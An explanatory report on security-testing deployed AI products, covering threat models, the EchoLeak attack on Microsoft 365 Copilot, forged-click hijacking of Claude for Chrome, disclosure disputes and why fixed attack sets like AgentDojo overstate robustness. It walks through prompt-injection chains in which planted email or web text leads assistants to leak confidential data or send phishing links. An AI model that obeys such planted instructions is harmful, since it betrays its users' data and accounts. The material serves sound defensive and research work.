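# Testing deployed AI tools for robustness and vulnerabilities: experiments, proofs and adequate evidence of security

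## What does it mean for an AI tool to be secure?

Security testing of AI products means deliberately attacking a chatbot, coding agent, browser agent or email assistant to find out whether it withstands people who want it to misbehave. Testers call an authorised attack of this kind red-teaming. Most such products run on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Users usually interact with the model as part of a deployed AI tool, which also includes instructions, filters, memory, connected tools and permissions. Testers take the assumption of an intelligent opponent from computer security, and much of their mathematics from adversarial machine learning, which grew out of work on spam filters and image recognition.

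### An email assistant and its weak points

Suppose an AI assistant reads a person's email, looks things up in their files and sends replies. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the software joins the request and the messages into one long text and passes it to the model. Anyone who sends the user an email can add to that text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many weaknesses of these products to this design, in which data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, so an attacker can write instructions in the place meant for data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three features that together let a stranger steal information: access to private data, exposure to content from outsiders, and a way to send things out. An email assistant needs all three to do its job.

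In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security built a working attack of this sort on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sends one email containing hidden instructions. When an employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material, follows the instructions, and places confidential details inside a web address in its answer. Copilot's interface loads images automatically, so it contacts that address without the employee clicking anything. A classifier that scans incoming text for planted instructions missed the attack because the email read like normal business correspondence. A filter that strips outside links missed one link format. A further rule limited images to approved sites, but one approved Microsoft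 service would fetch outside addresses on request.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and knew of no attacks on customers that had used it. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The paper discusses EchoLeak alongside ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data left from the provider's systems, so the victim's employer might find no trace on its own machines. In both attacks, each part looks legitimate when examined alone.

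The link filter, the image loading and the approved-sites rule are ordinary web software, and a test of Copilot's language model by itself would not have covered any of them. Testing only the model can also overcount successful attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest against a simulated email assistant, in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts between December 2024 and April 2025. An attempt counted only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the defences failed to flag it, and the model then called the email-sending function with the right recipient and content. About 29,000 distinct emails got the model to make that call, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the defences, so a test of the model without its defences would have counted nearly ten times as many successes.

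Testers also have to identify which product they are testing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that companies update many closed models without notice, so two teams may be attacking different systems when they believe they are attacking the same one.

### Reliability, robustness and security

An assistant is *reliable* if it does its job under ordinary variation, such as typing errors, long forwarded threads, or a message half in French. Reliability is an average over the mail people actually receive. *Robustness* concerns hard or hostile inputs, and researchers usually measure it by the worst result within a defined set of them. An assistant is *secure* if no attacker in a stated class succeeds by any route that class allows. A robust model can be part of an insecure product, as when the model reads every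 email correctly but a careless permission lets outsiders open the archive.

The gap between a system's average and worst-case performance is easy to underrate. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. An email assistant with that failure rate would be very reliable for everyday mail, but an attacker would deliberately search for an email that makes it fail, and could then send that email to every customer.

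Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that secure design has traditionally relied on components that behave identically each time, such as a hardware switch that stops the processor from running data as code. A language model in that position may refuse forbidden requests 99% of the time, but an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%.

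### Where the subject came from

By 2004 people were studying how to get spam past filters that learned from examples. About a decade later, researchers found that tiny changes to a photograph, often too small to see, could make an image classifier name the wrong object. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. The problem was attractive because it could be stated precisely. For an image *x*, an attacker could choose any *x′* whose distance from *x* was at most some small ε. A common limit was 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale of each pixel. Robustness was measured by the classifier's error on the worst permitted *x′*, averaged over many images *x*.

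Even this well-defined quantity was usually too hard to compute, so researchers had to estimate it by attacking the model. Weak attacks made weak defences look strong, because an attack shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the result it produced. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven published defences. In 2025 Rando and colleagues judged that robustness to small image changes was still largely unsolved.

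Security is much less precisely defined for language models than for image classifiers. The attacker may send any text, with no ε to limit it, and "harmful output" has no mathematical definition. Simple automated search beat any human at attacking image classifiers, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that skilled people still routinely outdid existing automated attacks on language models. The paper also argued that researchers had forgotten a lesson from the work on image classifiers, that a defence must be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat that particular defence.

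### Threat models

Calling an AI assistant secure means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model does this by stating what needs protection and what goals, knowledge, abilities and resources the attacker has. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence itself, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, a promise that the assistant never leaks mail is false if the attacker may pick up the user's unlocked laptop.

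The two email cases show how much such statements can differ in completeness.

| | Copilot attack, in Reddy and Gujral | Contest, in Abdelnabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Mail and files that the employee can open | Control over outgoing mail; at the hardest level, also a profit forecast in another email |
| Goal | Get confidential text out of the company | Make the assistant send set content to a set address |
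| Knowledge | No entry | How retrieval and each defence work, but not the hidden instructions or the sending function's exact name |
| Access | Can send emails or documents; cannot query Copilot | Can submit emails and learn which steps succeeded; cannot see the assistant's answer |
| Budget | No entry | No penalty for failed attempts |

The blanks matter because a repair might stop an attacker who sends one email but not one who sends ten thousand variants, and a threat model that omits the attacker's budget does not distinguish between them.

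Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model's parameters, can watch its internal states, and can compute how each change to the input would shift the output. With *outputs with scores*, the attacker can only send inputs, but receives the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words along with its outputs. With *outputs only*, the attacker sees what an ordinary customer sees. The last two are both forms of black-box access. A stranger who emails somebody else's assistant has less access than any of these, since the reply goes to the victim. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses a fourth label, *no-box*, for attackers with no knowledge and no direct access. In practice the stranger is usually better placed than that, because anyone can subscribe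 to the same product and test attacks on it first. NIST notes that some attacks found on models with public parameters also work on models that their owners keep private, so white-box attacks can matter to closed products too.

A defender should assume that the attacker knows the system's design, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning but allow small secrets if the defender can replace them easily and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. A random marker that the assistant generates anew for each message, to mark off text from outsiders, meets both conditions. The product's hidden instructions do poorly on the second, since NIST cites work in which a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of such instructions for certain combinations of model and data.

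Opinions differ more on how much time and computing power to assume an attacker has. *Obfuscated Gradients* holds that a defence which raises the time to find an attack from one second to ten has added no robustness. Nasr and colleagues likewise assume ample computing power, because they want to learn whether a defence works at all, and they do not count it as real protection if an attack takes a cluster of graphics processors a day. NIST gives more weight to the attacker's effort, reasoning that testing can close off enough routes to make an attack take more effort than would-be attackers will put in. Both positions are sensible, but whether a defence works at all is a different question from whether it will deter likely attackers. A company that relies on deterrence should state how much effort an attack would take.

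### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and gets the model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. If someone gets the email assistant to draft a convincing fraud letter, the harm falls on the recipient. In *prompt injection*, the attacker is usually a third party who plants instructions in content the tool reads, and the tool follows them against its user's wishes. The user is often the victim, as the employee and the company would have been in the Copilot case.

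NIST calls this second attack *indirect* prompt injection. It uses *direct* prompt injection for attacks in which a user types instructions that override those of the company that built the application, for example to reveal its hidden instructions or misuse a database behind it. The attacker is again the user, but the harm falls on the operator. In work on agents, "prompt injection" alone generally means the indirect kind.

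Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He complains that many developers now think it means jailbreaking, so they assume the worst outcome is embarrassment for the vendor and ignore a flaw that puts their own customers at risk.

The two attacks also need different tests. A jailbreaker sees every answer and can keep rephrasing the request, while the sender of a poisoned email may learn nothing until stolen data arrives. Success is also harder to judge for jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues observe that people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. A tester can check the records to see whether the assistant sent a particular email to a particular address, which is one reason Abdelnabi and colleagues built their contest around that action.

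### What attacks can refute and what they cannot confirm

With a threat model in place, a security claim about a tool *S* takes this form:

> For every attacker *a* in class *A*, the probability that *a* succeeds against *S* is at most *e*.

*A* contains every attacker the threat model allows, and *e* is the failure rate that the claimant accepts, often zero or near it. The negation, that some attacker in *A* succeeds with probability greater than *e*, is much easier to establish because it takes only one example. If *e* is zero, a single success refutes the claim. If *e* is one in a million, an attack that works three times in ten tries is nearly conclusive evidence against it.

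Confirming the claim by testing would require trying every member of *A*, which is practically endless when any email is allowed. If a thousand different attacks all fail, the results fit both the possibility that the claim is true and the possibility that the next attack will work. Herley (2016) writes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse."

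Herley points out that nobody can disprove the claim that an assistant is insecure without a certain filter, since years of use without harm may only mean that the harm has not happened yet. New attacks keep giving people reasons to add safeguards, but no observation can justify removing one. Claims about a stated period avoid this problem because anyone can check them once the period ends.

Failed attacks are still some evidence that an AI tool is secure. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal and say researchers can come to believe a defence is robust only by trying hard to defeat it and failing. The strength of the evidence from failed attacks depends on who tried, what they knew and how long they spent.

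A claim can also be true but useless because *A* was defined too narrowly. Copilot's approved-sites rule worked as written, since the user's screen contacted only an approved site, but the data still got out. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) concludes that all security claims have a lifetime, because each refers to a particular system and model of attack, and either may need revision.

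Two kinds of work provide evidence for or against such claims. The first is an *experiment*, which runs attacks against a particular version of a tool, under a stated threat model and with a rule for what counts as success. It usually produces an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attacked tasks on which an attack succeeds. An experiment tests the real product, but the next attack may overturn its findings.

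A *proof* starts from a mathematical description of the tool and of the class *A*, and derives either that no attacker in *A* can exceed *e* or that some attacker always will. The conclusion is certain for the tool and attackers as described, but Herley and van Oorschot stress in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that only observation can settle whether the description fits the product. If a proof wrongly assumes that attackers cannot do something, the first attacker who does it exposes the error, but observation can never show that a proof assumed a power attackers lack.

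## How do researchers find and confirm a vulnerability in a live AI product?

Researchers testing a live AI product usually have only a customer's account. They cannot see the source code or control when the company changes the product. They follow the same procedure as in ordinary security research. They map the product, guess where it trusts something it should not, test the guess on their own accounts, repeat the test, look for the cause, judge the severity, report the flaw, and test again after the repair. Language models make some of these steps harder, especially repeating a result and finding its cause.

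### From a map of the product to a confirmed flaw

The map is a list of everything the product reads and everything it can do. An email assistant reads messages from strangers, attachments, calendar invitations and shared files, and it may also read notes it saved in earlier conversations. Saved notes are easy to overlook because the damage comes later. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security firm Forcepoint in which an assistant picks up invisible text on a travel page, stores the claim that a certain firm handles emergency bookings, and recommends that firm a month later when the user's flight falls through. The list of actions should include side effects such as loading an image, because the EchoLeak attack used image loading to get data out of Copilot.

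Some of the interfaces researchers map are undocumented. Hand (2026), in *How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension*, was checking how programs on a workstation exchange messages when he noticed a channel that belonged to the extension and that any account on the machine could open. He found no documentation of what messages it accepted or what was listening at the other end.

The researcher picks a boundary on the map that looks weak, usually a place where an outsider's content can influence something that only the user should control. The researcher's guess about the weakness has to be specific enough that a test could show it is wrong. For example, "Text in an outsider's email can determine which web address Copilot puts in an answer" can be tested with two accounts, whereas "Copilot is vulnerable to prompt injection" is too vague to test.

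Researchers can act as both attacker and victim, using their own accounts. They put a made-up secret, such as a random string of letters, in one account's files and send the hostile email to that account from another. If the string turns up on a server they control, data has leaked, and no stranger's data was at risk. The random string also helps them distinguish a real leak from invented text, because language models can make up a plausible password or sales figure that looks leaked until someone checks it.

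A control makes the result much easier to interpret. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. One file also contained hidden text that software could extract, including a sixth problem. Howard used a fresh session and the same neutral request each time. Both assistants solved the five visible problems in both versions, but solved the sixth only when the file contained it, so the hidden text was almost certainly the cause. Other hidden instructions in the same file, including one that asked for the model's identity, had no visible effect. Howard ran each combination once and therefore claims only that the behaviour exists, not how often it happens.

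To find out which part of a product is at fault, researchers change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the email, the connected service, the permission setting or the model. If an attack still works after they switch models, the fault is probably in the surrounding software.

Severity is usually scored from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what privileges the attack needs, whether the victim has to act, and what damage follows. CVSS has only two ratings for attack difficulty, "low" and "high", so it cannot distinguish an injection that works half the time from one that always works. Scorers can also disagree, as they did over EchoLeak.

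After the vendor announces a fix, the researcher repeats the original attack and then tries variants, because a filter that recognises one email may miss a paraphrase of it.

### Why a result may not repeat

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same attack on the same product can work once and fail minutes later. An attack that succeeds one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, and an engineer needs 14 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A vendor's failure to reproduce a report is therefore weak evidence against it if the vendor tried only a few times. For example, GitHub first dismissed a report about its coding assistant as a known issue that it "could not reproduce", then paid the finder $500, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

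How much a high success rate shows also depends on the number of trials. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a 100% success rate in repeated controlled tests of ShadowLeak, the attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. An attack that works only 37% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

Silent updates add a second source of variation. Suppose an attack works in 8 of 10 tries on Monday and in 1 of 10 on Thursday. If nothing had changed, a drop that large would occur about three times in a thousand, so the researcher can be fairly sure something changed. The counts don't show whether the cause was a deliberate repair, a new model or a different way of looking up emails. Researchers can limit the problem by alternating attack and control runs within the same hour and rerunning an attack that used to work whenever a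 new one fails.

Hidden components make test results hard to interpret even when the product doesn't change. An attack may fail because the model ignored it, because a filter removed it, or because the product never retrieved the email, and the customer sees the same harmless answer in each case. Outsiders can occasionally infer hidden details from outputs, as one team did when it recovered the hidden size of a production model, but they can't see most of the components around a model. Howard, for instance, could not control how either assistant processed the quiz file.

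Researchers may also lose access to the product. A company's abuse detection has little basis for distinguishing testers from attackers, because both send the same inputs, and a suspended account can end a study halfway through. Sometimes the company discontinues the product. In late 2025 and early 2026, the firm Zenity reported ways to hijack Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas, and both were still unpatched when Zenity published in August 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI had by then scheduled Atlas to close on August 9, after which researchers could not retest it.

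Because of all this, a report that others can check should record:

- the version of every component that has one, and the date and time of each run, since a hosted service may have no public version number;
- the type of account and its settings, including permission modes, connected services and memory;
- the exact input and the full output, at least in the private copy that goes to the vendor;
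- the number of attempts and the number of failures, including approaches that the researcher gave up on;
- the rule for deciding that an attempt succeeded.

### EchoLeak, from first guess to repair

Aim Security's work on Microsoft 365 Copilot shows the whole procedure. Its co-founder Adir Gruss told the journalist Sharon Goldman that the team spent about three months working out how Copilot fitted together. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the firm's own account, describes how the attack grew out of several partial failures. An early version needed the employee to click a link in Copilot's answer. The team then tried an image, which a browser loads by itself, but a rule limiting images to approved sites blocked it. A route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, got round that rule only if the employee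 accepted an invitation from the attacker, but a route through Teams, Microsoft's chat service, needed nothing from the employee. The researchers learned from these attempts which defence had stopped each version and how to get past it.

Ravia's team still had to get Copilot to retrieve the hostile email. They thought that if Copilot searched by comparing numerical summaries of meaning, small spelling changes might greatly change a text's summary while leaving the text readable to the model. They tested this on a public OpenAI tool that produces such summaries and found similarity scores as low as 0.7 between a text and its altered copy, lower than the score between two phrases on unrelated subjects. But they did not know which tool Copilot used, or whether it searched that way at all, so they could not apply the idea. Instead, they sent one long email with sections on many common workplace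 topics, and Copilot retrieved it in response to various questions.

Aim showed that the complete chain worked against the live service in early 2025. Microsoft accepted the finding and listed it in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) as CVE-2025-32711, which leaves little doubt that the flaw existed. Ravia reports neither the number of attempts nor the rate of retrieval, so the published evidence does not show how likely an ordinary employee's question was to trigger the leak. Ravia labels the explanation of how retrieval works as a conjecture.

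Two of the firm's broader claims are weaker. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim wrote in its own FAQ on EchoLeak that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email, which would have removed the attacker's way in. Ravia also describes the result as a complete compromise of Copilot's data integrity. In security, integrity means that nobody has altered the data, but this attack copied data out, which harmed confidentiality.

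The claim of novelty also needs some qualification. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, calls the attack an extended variant of one that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Ravia answers that earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant at a hostile document or could extract only certain data, and that EchoLeak had neither limitation.

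Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim contacted Microsoft's security response team in January. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further related problems in May, and completed the repair that month. Gruss considered five months from discovery to publication very long for a flaw of this kind, and said it was partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new type of problem to them. Microsoft thanked Aim and said it was adding further layers of defence. Its assurance that no customers were harmed is based on records that only Microsoft holds.

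Outsiders cannot easily check the repair either. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product but gives no version number. After the repair, nobody outside the company could run the old service to compare it with the new one. Reddy and Gujral analysed the attack from published accounts and did not reproduce it independently. They mention changes that strip certain links and images from incoming mail, as well as reported options for keeping external messages away from Copilot.

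Such changes block particular routes. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting solution would require a redesign to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) later described another command injection flaw in the same product, which let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. This is consistent with Gruss's view but does not prove it.

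### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's Claude read pages and take actions in a browser where the user is already signed in to email and other accounts. In April, LayerX, a browser security firm, had already reported a flaw in the extension, which it called ClaudeBleed. The extension accepted commands from anything running on the claude.ai website without checking which program had sent them. Another extension with no special permissions could therefore run code on that site and give Claude any instruction.

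Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Manifold Security, another security firm, then found that a rogue extension could start these tasks by forging a click. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Claude's extension starts a task when it detects a click on a certain button, but it doesn't check whether a person or a program made the click, although the browser supplies that information. In the default mode, Claude still asks the user to approve the task. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs at once. Manifold scored the flaw's severity at 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on, so a severity score for this product means little without the setting it applies to.

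Manifold found the same behaviour with three Claude models, which is good evidence that the fault lies in the extension's code. The firm still classified the attack as indirect prompt injection, but that label fits poorly because the attacker writes no instructions and Claude receives a prompt that Anthropic wrote. A test suite of hostile web pages would have missed the flaw.

The evidence for the forged click is strong. Manifold triggered a task with a few lines of code in the browser's developer console, and the logs showed that the extension had accepted a click the browser had marked as artificial. The Hacker News then downloaded version 1.0.80, went through all 90 of its code bundles, and found no check for artificial clicks. The way Chrome lets extensions act on web pages implies that a hostile extension could do the same. Neither Manifold nor The Hacker News reported any theft of a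 real user's mail.

Manifold's second finding is that the side panel in which Claude runs skips all permission checks if its web address contains a certain setting. Only the extension itself can currently build that address. The Hacker News confirmed that the code behaves this way. Manifold warns that an attacker could silently read someone's account even in the default mode, but this would require another bug that nobody has found.

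Manifold reported both problems on May 21 against version 1.0.72, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day. Anthropic closed the first report because an existing internal report on ClaudeBleed already covered the wider problem, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix." It closed the second as informative because, Anthropic said, only its own software sets the address. The internal report was marked as resolved before June 9. On July 7 Manifold compared version 1.0.80 with the version it had first examined, eight releases earlier, and found the relevant code byte-for-byte identical. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* adds that the Manifold researcher Ax Sharma believed one extra line would fix the click problem. As of July 14 The Hacker News had found no patch, CVE entry or advisory.

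Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming or that the company had accepted the risk. In the default mode, the user must approve the action before a forged click can reach their mail, and a vendor might reasonably consider that enough. But users who had turned off the approval box had no way to know that the decision affected them.

The two cases differ most in how well outsiders can check them. Anyone could download the extension, see its version number and read the code, so a news site was able to confirm Manifold's finding within days. Outsiders had nothing to inspect in the Copilot case once Microsoft had repaired its servers. The published evidence on the extension stops at version 1.0.80. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended the beta in August, and a claim about the current release would need a new test.

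Researchers have continued to study the boundary between browser extensions and Claude. In *ThisBash Escape*, published in November 2026, Weizman reported that an extension able to control claude.ai could use a feature called Dispatch to run code on the user's computer, or on a different computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other routes remain because other Claude features also let a website direct an agent on the user's machine.

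### Permission to test someone else's product

Many of the steps above can break a product's terms of service, which commonly forbid reverse engineering and attempts to get round safeguards. They may also raise questions under computer crime law. In May 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing or closing an account. It also refers to security flaws, so it is less clear how far it protects someone who tests whether a chatbot will produce instructions for a weapon.

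Companies can fill the gap by giving permission in advance. A vulnerability disclosure programme sets out how to report a flaw, and a bug bounty pays for reports that meet its rules. HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) lists both among the company's services, alongside AI red-teaming. A programme may include a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. In return, researchers normally accept coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately and giving the vendor time to fix it before publishing. Aim did this with EchoLeak, publishing only after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

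Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established channel for reporting flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in one of these vendors' products can write to a general support address or publish the finding, but neither is likely to get the flaw repaired quietly. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), found that vendors usually accepted reports about data access and authorisation but often excluded jailbreaks.

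Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues proposed broader protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They argued that fear of lawsuits and account bans discourages independent testing, and asked companies for both a legal safe harbour and a technical one, which is a commitment not to suspend accounts for good-faith research. The technical safe harbour matters because a company can ban an account without going to court. One objection is that attackers would claim to be researchers, so a company would need a way to tell them apart, such as registration beforehand or a review after a ban.

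A follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with a wide scope, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system is meant for cases where several companies build on the same model, or where one attack works on models from different developers, problems that older software shares only in part. In these cases, a report to a single vendor may leave most of the affected users unprotected.

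### Does a jailbreak count as a vulnerability?

Vendors that exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties have some good reasons. A user who gets a chatbot to write something forbidden has not accessed anyone else's account or data. Often no line of code is at fault, and a slightly different wording may still work after a fix. A company that paid for every wording might have to keep paying indefinitely. It is also hard to decide how much to pay for a forbidden answer, since some of the information may be easy to find with a web search.

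Developers present refusals as safeguards, sometimes as the main reason a capable model is safe to release. A universal jailbreak, one reusable input that works on most harmful requests in a domain, defeats that safeguard for anyone who has it. Whether a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability therefore depends largely on what the vendor has promised. A company that relies on refusals to keep dangerous knowledge from its users has made a security claim and should want to hear about failures, while one that treats its content rules as a matter of taste can reasonably send jailbreak reports to the product team.

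The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) proceeded without settling the definition. In September 2025 they published AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, which examines how far the methods of vulnerability disclosure can be applied to AI safeguards. They use the term "safeguard bypass" and distinguish bounty programmes for bypasses from disclosure programmes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they saw new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic as a potentially useful strategy, by analogy with how disclosure has made ordinary software safer.

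Their suggested principles draw on the NCSC's existing disclosure toolkit and on AISI's experience judging a public red-teaming contest run with the firm Gray Swan, according to Professional Security. The analogy with ordinary software disclosure is a sensible starting point but is weakest at the repair stage. A vendor can close a report about ordinary software when the patch ships, but for a bypass it has to decide how many variants must fail before it closes the report.

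Researchers with official backing can avoid some of the difficulties of outside testing. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary collaborations in which its specialists look for vulnerabilities with Anthropic and OpenAI. Such work carries little risk of a ban, but it depends on the companies' continued consent, so it can only complement independent testing.

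### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

Even when rules for testing are published, people can disagree about whether a tester followed them. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup whose founders came from the US Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems. According to the *Washington Post*'s reading of Cathedral's draft report, relayed by Yildirim (2026) in *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, the agents took less than 12 hours to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages through flaws in other suppliers' business software. The agents targeted Anthropic's office systems rather than Claude, but tests of AI products raise the same questions about scope and conduct.

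Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. It accused Cathedral of violating the bounty programme's rules by failing to disclose the full extent of its activity. It also said the team had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The figure of 12 hours does not include those days. Both figures can be true, and readers need both to judge how hard the company was to attack.

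凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the same story, includes Cathedral's reply that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also thought Cathedral had exaggerated the consequences for national security. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the newspaper's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

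Stamos's opinion supports the finding but does not show whether Cathedral kept to the rules. That depends on the programme's wording and on access logs that the public has not seen. A vendor can have a fair complaint about a researcher's conduct even when the flaw the researcher reports is real. The case also exposes a gap in bounties generally. Anthropic can invite people to attack its own systems, but it cannot by itself authorise attacks on a supplier's software, which real attackers can still target.

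### Publishing and withholding details

One argument for publishing vulnerabilities is that users need to know about them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub all paid the researcher Aonan Guan for flaws in AI agent integrations, but none issued an advisory or a CVE entry. Anthropic expanded a security section in its documentation. Some customers had locked their systems to an older version of the software, and Guan worries that they may never learn they are exposed, because automated scanners look for CVE entries. Hosted services such as Copilot have less of this problem, because the vendor's fix reaches every user at once.

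Publication also lets others check a finding and puts pressure on a vendor that has stopped responding. Manifold published its Claude for Chrome finding about seven weeks after reporting it, when the code had not changed. Users then learned that they could protect themselves by turning off "Act without asking" and reviewing their other extensions. Aim's Gruss told Goldman that he also hoped publication would make other companies with similar weaknesses "wake up."

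Withholding details makes most sense while a flaw remains open and an attack takes little skill. Many attacks on AI tools consist of ordinary prose that anyone can copy without understanding why it works. LayerX's BioShocking attack, also from July 2026, needed only one web page to make AI browsers hand over passwords in controlled tests. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* summarises the responses of six vendors: OpenAI fixed its browser, Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act, and three smaller companies did not reply. Publishing full details after OpenAI's fix would not have harmed its users, but might have harmed users of the other browsers. Waiting for all six vendors to fix the flaw would have delayed publication indefinitely.

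Researchers can often separate the details users need from those attackers need. The affected versions, the cause, the risky settings and the number of attempts help people protect themselves and judge the evidence. The exact wording of a working attack mostly helps people who want to repeat it, so researchers can keep it private until the flaw is fixed or an agreed deadline has passed. Outsiders must then take the result partly on trust. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the full record to someone independent. Stamos read Cathedral's draft in a similar role, although a reader of a report can assess only what its writers included.

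## Why do tests with fixed attacks overstate robustness?

An attack is *static* if testers chose it before anyone built or examined the defence under test, and *adaptive* if it targets that defence. A static test of an email assistant might send it 500 hostile emails that other assistants have received and count how many work. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, and it lets a buyer compare two products on the same inputs. But it only shows how the assistant handles those 500 emails, and a claim of security covers every email an attacker could write.

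### AgentDojo and its bundled attack

Much of the evidence on this question comes from AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday agent tasks that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes its four simulated settings: a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office. AgentDojo pairs ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals to make 949 scenarios. In one, a user asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, Alice. The article's web page also contains a planted instruction to send Alice a phishing link. A program then checks the simulated Slack workspace to see whether the agent sent the link.

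AgentDojo includes a ready-made attack, a template that presents the attacker's goal as an important note to deal with before the user's task. Researchers can substitute their own attacks, but most published success rates for prompt injection come from fixed sets like this one.

A defence can score well on a fixed set of attacks and still offer little protection. Suppose a company trains a filter on a thousand known prompt injections, many of which tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The filter will probably catch other emails with that wording, including most of those in a public test set, because the training and test sets came from the same few sources. An attacker who learns about the filter can avoid that wording by presenting the same request as a routine office procedure. In most uses of machine learning, a model that does well only on familiar cases is still partly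 useful because most future cases will be familiar, but an attacker deliberately chooses unfamiliar ones.

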